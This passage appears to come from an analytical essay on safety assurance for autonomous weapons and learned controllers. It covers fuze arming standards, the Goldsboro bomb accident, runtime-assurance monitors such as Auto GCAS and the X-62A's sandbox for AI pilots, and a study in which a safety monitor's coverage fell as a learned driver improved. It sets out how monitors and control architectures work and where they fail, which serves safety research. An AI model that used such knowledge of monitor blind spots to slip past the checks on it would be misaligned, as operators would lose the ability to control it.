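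| Before the munition leaves the tube | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Before it reaches a safe distance | 1 in 1,000 | as low as practical |

The limits do not apply beyond that point. The previous version, *MIL-STD-1316E*, required engineers to calculate the failure rate only until safe separation, or until friendly forces no longer needed protection.

### How engineers argue for one in a million

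Fowler considers it unfeasible to demonstrate a failure rate of one in a million by testing finished devices. The two-lock rule makes this easier, because each lock can fail up to once in 1,000 times, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But multiplying them assumes that the locks fail independently, which is an assumption the Sizewell B bound was meant to avoid.

Fowler recognises this problem. Two mechanical locks that depend on the same housing are not fully independent, because a cracked housing can release both. Such dependence can be harder to see in electronics. In one of Fowler's examples, a fuze receives a 15-volt signal for the intent to launch and a 10-volt signal for the missile's first manoeuvre. A stray 28-volt current from the missile's power supply could satisfy both conditions. Requiring physically different conditions is meant to remove such shared causes,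 and it is more convincing when the fuze senses acceleration or airspeed directly than when it receives both conditions as voltages.

Since 1957 the Navy had put more than 175,000 devices of one mechanical family into service without a safety failure. Fowler attributes this largely to their use of launch acceleration. The record is compatible with the one-in-a-million limit, but it is not enough to show that the devices meet it. If we knew nothing else about them, the n/(n + t) rule would give only about a 15 per cent chance that the next million would also be free of failures. Devices that exactly met the limit would have a 37 per cent chance.

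Engineers instead submit a fault tree to a review board. This is a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. If an accident requires two independent failures, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either failure is enough, the analyst adds them and subtracts the overlap. Redington describes the tree's main purpose as showing that no single failure can arm the fuze, and lists historical documents, handbooks and "conservative engineering judgment" as sources for the probabilities. The final figure is therefore partly an opinion, as is a probability of imperfection.

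Redington reports that Army reviewers want software and microprocessor logic assigned a failure probability of around 100 per cent in the fault tree. The analyst can then ignore everything inside the software, provided that a simple gate with a low failure probability stands between it and the explosion. If the software always gives the wrong command and the gate wrongly lets it through once in a million times, the chance of an unintended explosion is still one in a million. Fuze engineers already use this method, which is very close to the proposal for learned targeting software.

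The gate has to be simple enough to justify the figure. *Evolving Requirements for the Use of Logic Devices* (Hughes, 2011) sets out rules for building safety features from electronic logic. Each feature must use the least complex device that can practically do the job. If all the safety features use logic devices, at least two must use dissimilar types, so that one design flaw is less likely to defeat both. The devices must not be reprogrammable. Directive 3000.09 calls for targeting algorithms that can be reprogrammed rapidly, so a weapon that follows both sets of rules needs a firm boundary between its targeting software and the gate.

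That boundary fails if the gate accepts whatever the software reports. Fowler considers a fuze that gets its evidence of launch from the guidance computer. Because that computer might be malfunctioning, it would itself need a safety failure rate of one in a million, which would cost too much in most cases. *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) presents a similar case, in which the guidance processor confirms that it has measured an acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds. The quiz treats this arrangement as invalid, partly because the fuze doesn't sense the acceleration itself.

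A sound design also depends on correct manufacture. Fowler describes a launch latch whose surface was accidentally hardened during heat treatment at the factory. This left tiny cracks, and the technician did not report the mistake. The latch later broke in drop and safety tests, although the unit had passed all the tests required by the military standard. Probabilities of imperfection do not cover manufacturing faults like this one, because those probabilities concern the design.

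Fuzes are harder to design for armed drones. Many drones take off gently, and Fowler notes that a fuze armed by acceleration is no use on a munition that never exceeds 1 g. A drone may also return with its warhead unused, so the fuze has to become safe again. Ostar-Exel and Picinic list new guidance for remotely controlled fuzes on armed drones. They also cite a July 2025 order that weapons boards respond within 30 days to requests to arm small drones, which leaves little time to review an unfamiliar fault tree.

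### Torpedoes that turned back

On 25 October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* fired a Mark 18 torpedo that circled back and sank it. A circular run had sunk another submarine, the *Tullibee*, in March of that year. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* records both losses and adds that the Navy never completely fixed the same problem in its older Mark 14, though no American submarine is known to have been lost to a circling Mark 14.

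The Mark 18 was meant to follow a set course rather than home on a target, and a steering fault alone was enough to make it run in a circle. Homing adds another way for a torpedo to hit the ship that launched it, because it may find that ship while searching for a target. According to NavWeaps, a naval weapons reference site, the specifications for the post-war Mark 35 homing torpedo called for an "anti-circular feature" to stop the weapon from turning back on the ship or submarine that fired it.

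A monitor for this purpose can be very simple. A gyroscope records the launch direction, and a switch stops the motor or disables the warhead if the torpedo turns too far from it, for example by 180 degrees. The switch works without information about what the homing system has detected. The safe state is usually easy to accept, since a disabled torpedo sinks or drifts and the crew loses one shot.

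The gyroscope matters more than the switch because the torpedo may steer by the same gyroscope. If it sticks, the steering may hold the rudder over while the monitor registers no turn, so one fault would both cause the circular run and prevent the monitor from detecting it. A separate heading sensor removes that shared cause but adds equipment to a cramped hull.

Heading is also an imperfect measure of danger to the launcher. The Mark 35 could be set to circle left or right as part of its search, which a strict limit on turning would have prevented. A designer could apply the limit only on the way out to the search area, or combine it with distance travelled, but each exception leaves a time when the torpedo can turn back unchecked. A heading check also would not protect a neutral ship, such as a ferry straight ahead, because the torpedo could home on it without turning far enough to trip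 the switch.

### The Goldsboro accident

The designers of nuclear weapons faced a harder problem, because an accident may expose a weapon to much the same conditions as its intended use. On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 bomber failed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the aircraft broke up with two hydrogen bombs aboard. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998), a Sandia National Laboratories paper, gives the height at which the bombs separated as between 2,000 and 10,000 feet. One came down by parachute with little damage, and the other fell free and broke apart on impact. Neither produced a nuclear explosion.

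The parachuted bomb went through much of its normal attack sequence. As it left the disintegrating aircraft, the arming rods pulled out as they would in a deliberate release. A pressure switch operated, the parachute opened, a timer ran and a thermal battery started. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch in its nose sent the firing signal. Most of these parts worked correctly, in that they responded to the conditions their designers had chosen, but nobody had ordered an attack. The ready-safe switch, which the crew controlled from the aircraft, was still set to safe and prevented the bomb from detonating.

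Parker Jones, a safety specialist at Sandia, later reviewed the accident in a document that has since become public (Lincoln Daily News, 2013). Jones counted four safety mechanisms in the bomb. One was not effective in the air, and the break-up of the aircraft defeated two more. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe, and Jones concluded that the bomb was not safe enough to carry on airborne alert. An analyst who assigned each mechanism a failure rate of one in 1,000 and multiplied the rates would have put the chance of all four failing at one in a trillion, but this single accident removed most of that supposed protection.

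Maggelet (2013), a historian of nuclear weapons accidents, rejects the claim that the bomb was one step from detonation. He argues that the last barrier, the ready-safe switch, could not turn to "arm" by itself, because two crew members had to apply power from the aircraft at a specific voltage and current for a specific time.

The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety Issues, 1957-1986* (2014) draws on another declassified Sandia report. Both bombs had been set to safe before the accident, but the force of the crash started mechanical actions in them. Investigators found the free-falling bomb's switch in the armed position, apparently turned by the impact that wrecked it.

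Both sides agree that the switch on the parachuted bomb stayed at safe and that this prevented a detonation, but they disagree about how easily an accident could have moved or bypassed it. Maggelet is right that the normal arming procedure was demanding, but a crash could affect the switch without anyone following that procedure. Plummer and Greenwood explain that motors running on 28-volt aircraft power operated most safety switches of the period, and that in a fire 28 volts can relatively easily reach the terminals. The break-up of an aircraft with live wiring could plausibly do the same. Jones's worry about the switch therefore seems reasonable, even if "one step away" exaggerates how close the bomb came to detonating.

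### Strong links, weak links and the exclusion region

Earlier analysts had tried to solve the problem with elaborate fault trees based on assumptions about what an accident would do to a weapon, for instance that solder would melt and break the circuits, or that a short to ground would disable the system. Plummer and Greenwood call this a "fatal flaw" because some of the assumptions had no technical basis. A short to ground, for example, might cause further unpredictable damage instead.

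Sandia reduced the number of parts on which nuclear safety depends. Designers put the components needed for a detonation inside an exclusion region, a volume surrounded by a barrier against electrical and other energy. A perfect barrier would prevent intentional as well as accidental detonation, so the barrier has a gate, called a strong link, which stays closed until it receives a particular pattern of pulses.

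Strong links are mechanical because engineers can predict how mechanisms behave. Workers assemble the tiny parts by hand, sometimes with a microscope and tweezers (Sandia Lab News, 2013). To open a strong link, two independent drivers must move in the right order through a pattern that often has 24 steps. In most designs a single wrong step locks the mechanism, and later signals can neither advance nor reset it. If each of 24 steps had an independent 50% chance of being right, random pulses would open the link about once in 17 million attempts. Electrical noise in a burning aircraft isn't random in this way, so analysts also choose patterns that natural sources are unlikely to produce. A steady 28 volts, which might have been enough to turn an older switch, will not open a strong link.

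A typical weapon has two strong links of different types in series, each with its own pattern. One pair from the 1970s consisted of an "intent" link, meant to establish that someone had deliberately sent the command, and a "trajectory" link, meant to establish that the weapon was in flight as it would be in an attack.

A hot enough fire will eventually destroy any barrier. Designers therefore include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. A common choice is the capacitor that stores the firing energy. In a jet-fuel fire, its materials melt and it fails before the strong link does, so the weapon becomes permanently inoperable while it is still protected.

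The American numerical requirements date from 1968 and are named after Carl Walske, a defence official. The probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, or one in a million per accident. Nobody can test either figure directly. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. But a 2 per cent chance of nuclear detonation per accident would still have given about an even chance of that record, so the case for one in a million has to come from the design.

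That design case is strong but not perfect, as its history shows. In the first generation, the capacitor was not always close to the strong link, so a local hot spot could have destroyed the strong link before the capacitor. High voltage could jump across open electrical contacts. Reviewers also considered accidents that exposed the detonator cables, through which energy might have bypassed the strong link. Each of these weaknesses made the weapon less safe than its designers supposed, even if the mechanism recognised its code flawlessly. Later designs addressed them with magnetic links and with a strong link at the detonator itself.

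### A valid launch at the wrong target

Each of these devices uses a physical fact as evidence that somebody meant to use the weapon, or that the weapon has moved away from the people who launched it. None of them checks whether the target is the right one. An intent strong link opens for the correct code whether the aim point is a missile silo or a city chosen by mistake. Fowler notes that the safety requirements of MIL-STD-1316 normally don't apply to the part of a fuze that detects the target.

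A fuze on a drone with learned targeting software therefore removes almost none of the risk of a wrong engagement. By the time the software mistakes a family's truck for a military one, the drone has flown well clear of its operators and both locks have released as they should. Nearly all the software's errors fall in w2, so reducing the probability of early arming from one in a million to zero would not protect the people in the truck.

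The methods can still be used in a targeting monitor if it has something suitable to sense. Acceleration works well because a missile accelerates when launched but not while stored. There is no comparably simple physical difference between soldiers and civilians, and both can drive the same trucks on the same roads.

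## Runtime assurance in fighter aircraft, from Auto GCAS to the X-62A

Unlike an unarmed fuze, a fighter diving towards the ground is not in a safe state, and blocking the pilot's latest command would leave it in the dive. A monitor for an aircraft therefore needs a second controller that can fly the aircraft out of danger, and it has to hand over control while there is still room to recover.

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it runs and intervening when necessary, instead of proving beforehand that it will always behave safely. The US Air Force began fitting a runtime assurance system to its F-16 fighters in 2014, and has since let software trained by machine learning fly a modified F-16 within similar limits.

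### The simplex architecture

The usual design is the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes its parts. An unverified controller, which can be a human pilot, conventional software or a neural network, flies the aircraft most of the time. A trusted backup controller does something simpler, such as levelling the wings and climbing. A decision module predicts what the aircraft will do next and gives control to the backup before the aircraft breaks a safety limit. The unverified controller is the complex channel, and the decision module and the backup together form the monitor.

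The difficulty is timing. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving towards it at 100 miles an hour. The car still satisfies a rule against collisions because it has not hit anything, but a collision is now unavoidable. They therefore distinguish two sets of states, where a state means all the quantities needed to predict the motion, such as position, speed and direction. The constraint set contains every state that satisfies the rule at this moment. The safe set contains only the recoverable states, from which the backup can go on satisfying the rule indefinitely.

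For a car heading straight at a wall, a short formula describes the safe set. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking available, the car needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is in the safe set when

v² ≤ 2ad.

At 20 metres a second, with braking of 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop. A backup that starts braking 30 metres from the wall can stop the car in time, but 24 metres is too late.

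The switching rule follows from this. Write x for the current state, u for the command that the unverified controller wants to give, and F(x, u) for the state that this command would produce one step later. Then:

if F(x, u) is in the safe set, apply u; otherwise apply the backup's command.

Safety follows by induction. An aircraft that is in the safe set now will still be in it at the next step. The decision module lets a command through only after checking that the next state is in the set. If the backup takes over instead, the aircraft stays in the set because the set contains only states from which the backup can keep it there. The same reasoning applies to every later step. The argument depends on the aircraft starting in the safe set, the prediction being accurate and the sensors reporting the true state, but not on the behavior of the unverified controller.

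The induction holds for any controller, so engineers don't have to repeat the proof each time they retrain a learned one. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the unverified controller and don't regard runtime assurance as a substitute for that confidence.

A fighter's safe set is too complicated for a formula like the car's, because it depends on the aircraft's speed and attitude and on the shape of the ground below. The decision module can instead test one state at a time. It simulates the backup's recovery from that state for a fixed number of seconds and checks that the whole path stays within the limit and ends somewhere already known to be safe, such as a steady circle at a safe height. With a longer simulation, the module can recognise more recoverable states, but the predictions become more sensitive to noise.

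### What the proofs assume

In the original simplex design, engineers have to prove in advance that the backup works from every state in which it might take over, which is hard for a complicated aircraft. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks during operation, so even the backup can be an unverified neural network.

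At each step, the unverified controller generates a command, and the backup generates a sequence of commands that begins with it. The decision module simulates the sequence. If the aircraft's motion is partly uncertain, the module calculates all the states the aircraft could reach. If the sequence would keep the aircraft within the limits permanently, the module carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the sequence fails this check, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

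The induction now applies to the stored plan. The first plan is safe, and only another safe plan can replace it, so the aircraft always has a safe plan available. This holds even if both controllers produce wrong outputs. Engineers still have to trust the decision module, its model of how the aircraft moves, and the initial plan.

A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy this theorem. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, that the unverified controller keeps full control if each of its commands leaves a safe way out and the backup and decision module are good enough to find it. In a later version of the work, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues warn that the method is a poor fit for systems in which the checks often run out of time.

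Their demonstration used imperfect neural networks to steer a group of simulated F-16s across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the networks alone were in control. With the decision module added, 15 aircraft crossed and stayed at least 1,500 feet apart by circling one another like cars on a roundabout.

NASA researchers took the opposite approach and did more of the proof in advance. Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, expressed the simplex architecture in a language that a computer can check, and proved a general rule about it. A designer who wants to use the rule has to establish three facts:

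- The system starts in a safe state, and either the monitored condition holds or the system is already in a condition from which the backup can take over.
- While the unverified controller is in charge, the system stays safe between checks, and whenever the monitored condition fails, the backup can still take over.
- From any such handover, the backup keeps the system safe.

The rule then guarantees that the whole system is safe, and the proof treats the unverified controller as a black box.

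A real monitor samples its sensors at intervals, so a danger can develop between checks. In one example, a drone follows another and must not get too close. If the gap can shrink by 20 metres a second and the monitor checks it every half second, the gap can shrink by 10 metres before the monitor detects a problem. The trigger distance has to include those 10 metres as well as the braking distance. While constructing the proof, Slagel and colleagues found that it also needed an upper limit on the time between checks, which gives engineers a concrete requirement for the sensors.

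The examples depend on assumptions about the other aircraft. One assumes that the leading drone never flies slower than a known minimum speed, and another that an intruder approaches from straight ahead in a corridor between buildings. These assumptions may be reasonable for parcel deliveries, but an enemy who knew about them would have good reason to violate them. The examples also treat the measured positions as correct, so the proofs don't reduce the risk from faulty sensors.

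### How Auto GCAS recovers a diving fighter

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, flying nearby, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. At about the third call the aircraft rolled its wings level and pulled up without input from the student, and it recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

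Hobbs and colleagues open their tutorial with this rescue by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. The property it monitors is that the aircraft will not hit the ground. Checking this requires the aircraft's position and motion, from the navigation system, and a stored digital map of terrain heights. The F-16's only backup manoeuvre is to roll the wings level and then pull up at 5 g.

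Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would follow if it started now, and compares that path with the terrain plus a safety buffer. If the path would enter the buffer, the system takes control. A pilot can therefore dive at a mountain without triggering the system, as long as the predicted recovery stays outside the buffer. The system returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the ground.

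One fixed manoeuvre isn't always the best escape, since a turn might sometimes avoid a ridge more easily. But engineers can verify a single manoeuvre thoroughly in advance, and it needs little computing power. Pilots also recognise it because they are trained to fly it themselves.

Most of Auto GCAS's weak points are in the data it uses. If the navigation system wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, the recovery maneuver could roll the aircraft over and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore tests the equipment it relies on and doesn't act if a supporting subsystem has failed. An error in the terrain map is harder to detect in flight, because the software could be working correctly but comparing the predicted path with the wrong terrain.

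Auto GCAS is worth having even though it is imperfect. Hobbs and colleagues give its reliability as 98 per cent. An undated Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 pilot deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. A 50-fold reduction in fatal ground collisions is a large benefit, even though a fuze that failed one time in 50 would be unacceptable.

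That 98 per cent measures coverage, the share of hazardous situations that the monitor averts, and it applies to only one kind of accident. AFRL attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes of this kind. Multiplying the two figures suggests that Auto GCAS could prevent about 73 per cent of those deaths. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses to the same kind of crash, so even a system that prevented all such crashes would not prevent roughly three-quarters of the losses.

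The estimate also applies to accidents involving human pilots. A machine-learned pilot doesn't faint, but it may fly into situations that no human would, and its mistakes can change as it learns. The same monitor could therefore cover a smaller share of its accidents.

As of June 2023, AFRL credited Auto GCAS with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft (Castrejon, 2023, *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*). Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16 and helped develop the system, gives the same totals on its page *Auto GCAS*. These totals leave out crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they can't be used to calculate how often it fails to intervene when it should. The system is also not designed to prevent every crash. For example, it does not act during a landing or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre.

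AFRL says Auto GCAS was introduced on the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

### Why preventing collisions came last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements, and preventing collisions came third. The table gives a selection from Hobbs and colleagues.

| Rank | Requirement | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | The system does not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or after the failure of a subsystem it needs. The pilot can interrupt a recovery. |
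| 2 | Do not interfere | The system does not act during landing. The pilot can switch it off and choose the level of protection. |
| 3 | Prevent collisions | The system starts a recovery when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a buffer. |

Hobbs and colleagues consider this order critical to the system's acceptance, although it seems odd for a collision-avoidance system. Fighter pilots fly low and fast on purpose, and a needless intervention could spoil an attack or cause an accident. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

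Littlewood and Rushby's risk formula has separate terms for missed and needless interventions, but the pilot's remark suggests that needless ones can lead to missed ones. If pilots switch the monitor off after a needless intervention, the harm from that false alarm includes every later accident the monitor would have prevented. The ignored fuel-level device on the Airbus A340 may have been a similar case.

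The designers needed to know how late a recovery has to be before a pilot will accept it. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results they set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time than that remaining does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

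That leaves a narrow interval in which to act. The F-16 in the 2016 incident was falling at more than 900 feet a second on average, or at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. Starting the recovery earlier than the limit would annoy an alert pilot, and starting it after zero would be too late. The prediction, the map and the navigation system all have to be accurate enough for the recovery to start inside that interval.

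Auto GCAS has a normal mode and a "min" mode for very low flight, which uses smaller buffers and offers less protection. Pilots choose the mode and can also turn it off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn it off made pilots trust the system more. The aircraft's safety therefore depends partly on the pilot's settings, just as the safety of a weapon with a map check depends partly on how large an area the commander draws.

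### Learned pilots on the X-62A

The decision module in a simplex design works the same way whether a person or a program is flying, so the Air Force could use similar protection to test machine-learned pilots. Its test aircraft, the X-62A VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, developers from Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA, loaded AI agents into the X-62A and flew it over several days at Edwards Air Force Base in California (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023).

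The agents controlled the aircraft's flight path. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between then and September 2023, with changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. That month the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* describes how it began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour, a speed at which an aircraft covers that distance in little more than a second.

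Two pilots sat in the X-62A in case something went wrong. Castrejon describes the automatic protection as a "sandbox". Engineers set tighter limits for the agent than the aircraft's own limits, such as its maximum speed. If the aircraft exceeded the agent's limits, control passed to a pilot, who could recover it. This is a simplex design with a person as the trusted backup. Because a pilot's response can't be formally proven, the gap between the two sets of limits had to leave enough time for the pilot to react.

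The arrangement let the team fly software it did not yet trust. James Valpiani, head of the Air Force's Test Pilot School, told Prince in *The AI Test Force* that the X-62A could test "very low-maturity software solutions that may perform poorly" without putting the aircraft or its crew at real risk. Engineers retrained the agents daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. An official quoted by AFRL credited the aircraft's safety trip system with letting the team fly updated agents again within hours, without airworthiness problems. For an aircraft's movement, runtime assurance therefore solves much of the problem that retraining creates for testing.

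According to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024), the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about the agents themselves. Even if one unchanged agent had flown all 21 flights, there would be only about an even chance under the n/(n + t) rule that the next 21 would also be clean, and the software kept changing. The record also reflects the protection provided by the trip system and the crew, so judging the agents alone would require knowing how often either had to take over.

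Later tests focused on the safety system itself. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes X-62A flights in September 2024 with a system that smoothly blends the pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. The aircraft passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. A person flew throughout, though the system is also meant to work with autonomous controllers. The pilot's attempts to exceed the limits were a demanding test, but a neural network might produce rapid sequences of commands that no human pilot would.

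*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied runtime assurance to a neural network trained to fly, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analysed a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network would rejoin a formation behind another aircraft. It assumed favourable conditions: good visibility, an altitude band that excluded any collision with the ground, and reasonable manoeuvres by the aircraft in front. A safety pilot would be ready to take over.

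### Sensors, uncrewed aircraft and allied projects

Until recently, AI agents on the X-62A depended heavily on simulated information about their opponents. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticised the aircraft's tests for lacking real sensors and uncooperative adversaries. The first gap narrowed in April 2026, when an AI agent used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet in eight flights (Ryan, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, 2026). The testers had supplied the target, so the agent didn't have to decide whether it was legitimate.

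A second programme that month tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators. Kohler's official account, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports the tests but gives no results for the rules. Such limits are more like those on a weapon than a maximum speed is, because they can express what a commander wants as well as what an airframe can withstand.

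By July 2026, the Air Force and DARPA were also testing AI in other modified F-16s, with a person supervising and able to step in (D'Urso, 2026, *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*). Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A, a candidate for the Air Force's planned fleet of combat drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, made its first autonomous flight in the autumn (Daleo, 2026, *Northrop Grumman’s Talon Blue Conducts First Autonomous Flight*).

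Such an aircraft has no pilot in the cockpit to take over. A remote operator might help, but the radio link can fail or be too slow, so the aircraft needs an automatic backup for at least some emergencies. The designers would also have to reconsider the ranking that worked for Auto GCAS, because there is no pilot on board to interrupt a bad recovery or to be killed in a crash, although people on the ground might be.

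An uncrewed aircraft may also need several monitors, and their recovery manoeuvres can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace, it avoids the ground even if that means crossing the boundary. An integrated design could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop. For an armed drone, somebody has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.

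Japan and the United States are jointly developing runtime assurance for drones in a project called SAMURAI. A short summary by the Royal Australian Air Force describes drones that monitor their own performance and work with next-generation fighters. If the same learned software both flies the drone and monitors its performance, the same fault could affect both tasks, and the simplex argument would not apply.

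### Applying runtime assurance to the choice of target

Auto GCAS made its first rescue during an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, a split second before impact, the system pulled an aircraft out of a steep strafing run, in which a pilot dives while firing at a ground target. Auto GCAS only prevents collisions with the ground, so it would have done the same if the pilot had been shooting at the wrong vehicle.

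Ground avoidance is well suited to a monitor because the monitor can predict the aircraft's path from physics and instrument readings, check that path against a map of the ground, and use a recovery maneuver that engineers have tested. A weapon's designers can use the same methods to enforce limits on movement, such as keeping a drone away from friendly aircraft or inside a block of airspace.

Designers can also use the concept of recoverable states to find the last moment when a diving munition can turn away from its target. Suppose an empty field lies 150 metres to one side of the aim point and the munition can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared. Reaching the field takes √(2 × 150 / 20), or about 3.9, seconds. A monitor could therefore require a final confirmation of the target at least four seconds before impact, and steer the munition into the field if none arrived. The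 monitor could calculate that deadline fairly accurately, but the confirmation would have to come from a person or from software that examines the target.

As with false recoveries, a monitor that often blocked valid attacks would give commanders a reason to switch it off or draw larger permitted areas, and either would let more wrong attacks through.

A monitor has no equivalent of the terrain map for checking the choice of target. A military truck and a family's truck can pass the same point at the same speed, so any rule that uses only position and velocity must either permit both attacks or block both. The induction does not help either, because it requires the decision module to tell whether each command leads to a recoverable state, and no later command can undo a hit on the wrong truck. The module would have to judge every target correctly before the munition's last chance to turn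 away. A camera and a learned model might tell the two trucks apart most of the time, but the simplex argument requires a decision module that makes no errors, however many the unverified controller makes.

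## A simulated car whose monitor lost coverage as its driver improved

A decision module that makes no errors protects an aircraft from any controller. Most real monitors make errors, so engineers describe them by their coverage, the share of hazards they avert. A monitor's coverage can change when the system it monitors changes. Suppose a car's learned driver creates one hazard every 1,000 km and the monitor averts 90 per cent of hazards. The car should then crash about once every 10,000 km. If coverage stayed at 90 per cent for every version of the driver, engineers could measure the monitor once and afterwards test only the driver each time they retrained it.

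Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this shortcut illusory because a monitor handles some hazards better than others, and the driver determines which ones arise. They built a small simulation to test whether training the driver further could reduce the monitor's coverage, or even make the whole car less safe.

### Five drivers and one monitor

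The driver was a single neural network that turned sensor data directly into driving commands. It learned by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a program through trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training, which gave them five drivers to compare.

The monitor had no learned parts and stayed the same throughout. It used lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, to find objects ahead of the car. It compared two successive measurements to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and triggered emergency braking if the car was getting too close to stop. The driver used different sensors, which removed one possible shared cause of failure.

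The tests took place in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The researchers planned 150 trips through a simulated town and ran each one at four traffic levels. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles, and the heaviest had twice as many of each. Four random variations of each combination made 2,400 scenarios, and all five drivers attempted every scenario.

Each driver first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor running. They logged alerts throughout but allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, because braking for an early false alarm might slow the car enough that it never met the original hazard. Coverage was the share of recorded crashes that this braking prevented.

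This method shows what the monitor would have done about each crash, but it favours the monitor because under it the monitor could prevent crashes but never cause them. The false alarm rate was between 0.4 and 1 per cent. If that rate is per simulation step, at ten steps a second, the monitor gave a false alarm every 10 to 25 seconds on average. Braking hard that often on a real road would risk rear-end collisions.

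### Fewer errors but more crashes

The largest reversal came at the traffic level with twice as many vehicles and the normal number of pedestrians:

| Training stage | Driver's own crashes per km | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The monitor made every driver safer. But between stages 2 and 5, the driver's crash rate fell by 26 per cent without the monitor and rose by 18 per cent with it.

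Terrosi and colleagues explain that the driver learned to deal with many situations that had previously needed the monitor. The hazards it still created were harder for the monitor to handle. Multiplying the crash rate by the coverage gives the number of crashes the monitor prevented, which fell from about 0.52 per km at stage 2 to 0.31 at stage 5. The number it missed rose from 0.17 per km to 0.20.

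Their explanation accounts for the drop in coverage but not for the rise in the crash rate with the monitor. If training had removed only errors that the monitor could catch, that rate would have stayed at 0.17. The driver must also have started to create more hazards that the monitor couldn't handle. It might have driven faster, for example, leaving less room to brake, but the published figures don't show the cause.

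The crash rate with the monitor rose at all four traffic levels between stages 2 and 5, by 4 to 18 per cent. Averaged over the four levels, the stage 5 car crashed 0.174 times per km. Engineers who measured coverage at stage 2 and assumed it still applied at stage 5 would have predicted 0.107, which is 39 per cent too low.

The published tables have no error bars. Each driver made 600 runs at each traffic level, with at most one crash per run. By a rough calculation that treats the runs as independent, chance alone would produce a rise like the one from 0.17 to 0.20 about one time in 20, even if every run ended in a crash. The fall in coverage is much too large to be due to chance. The rise in crashes is less certain, but it is more believable because it appears at all four traffic levels.

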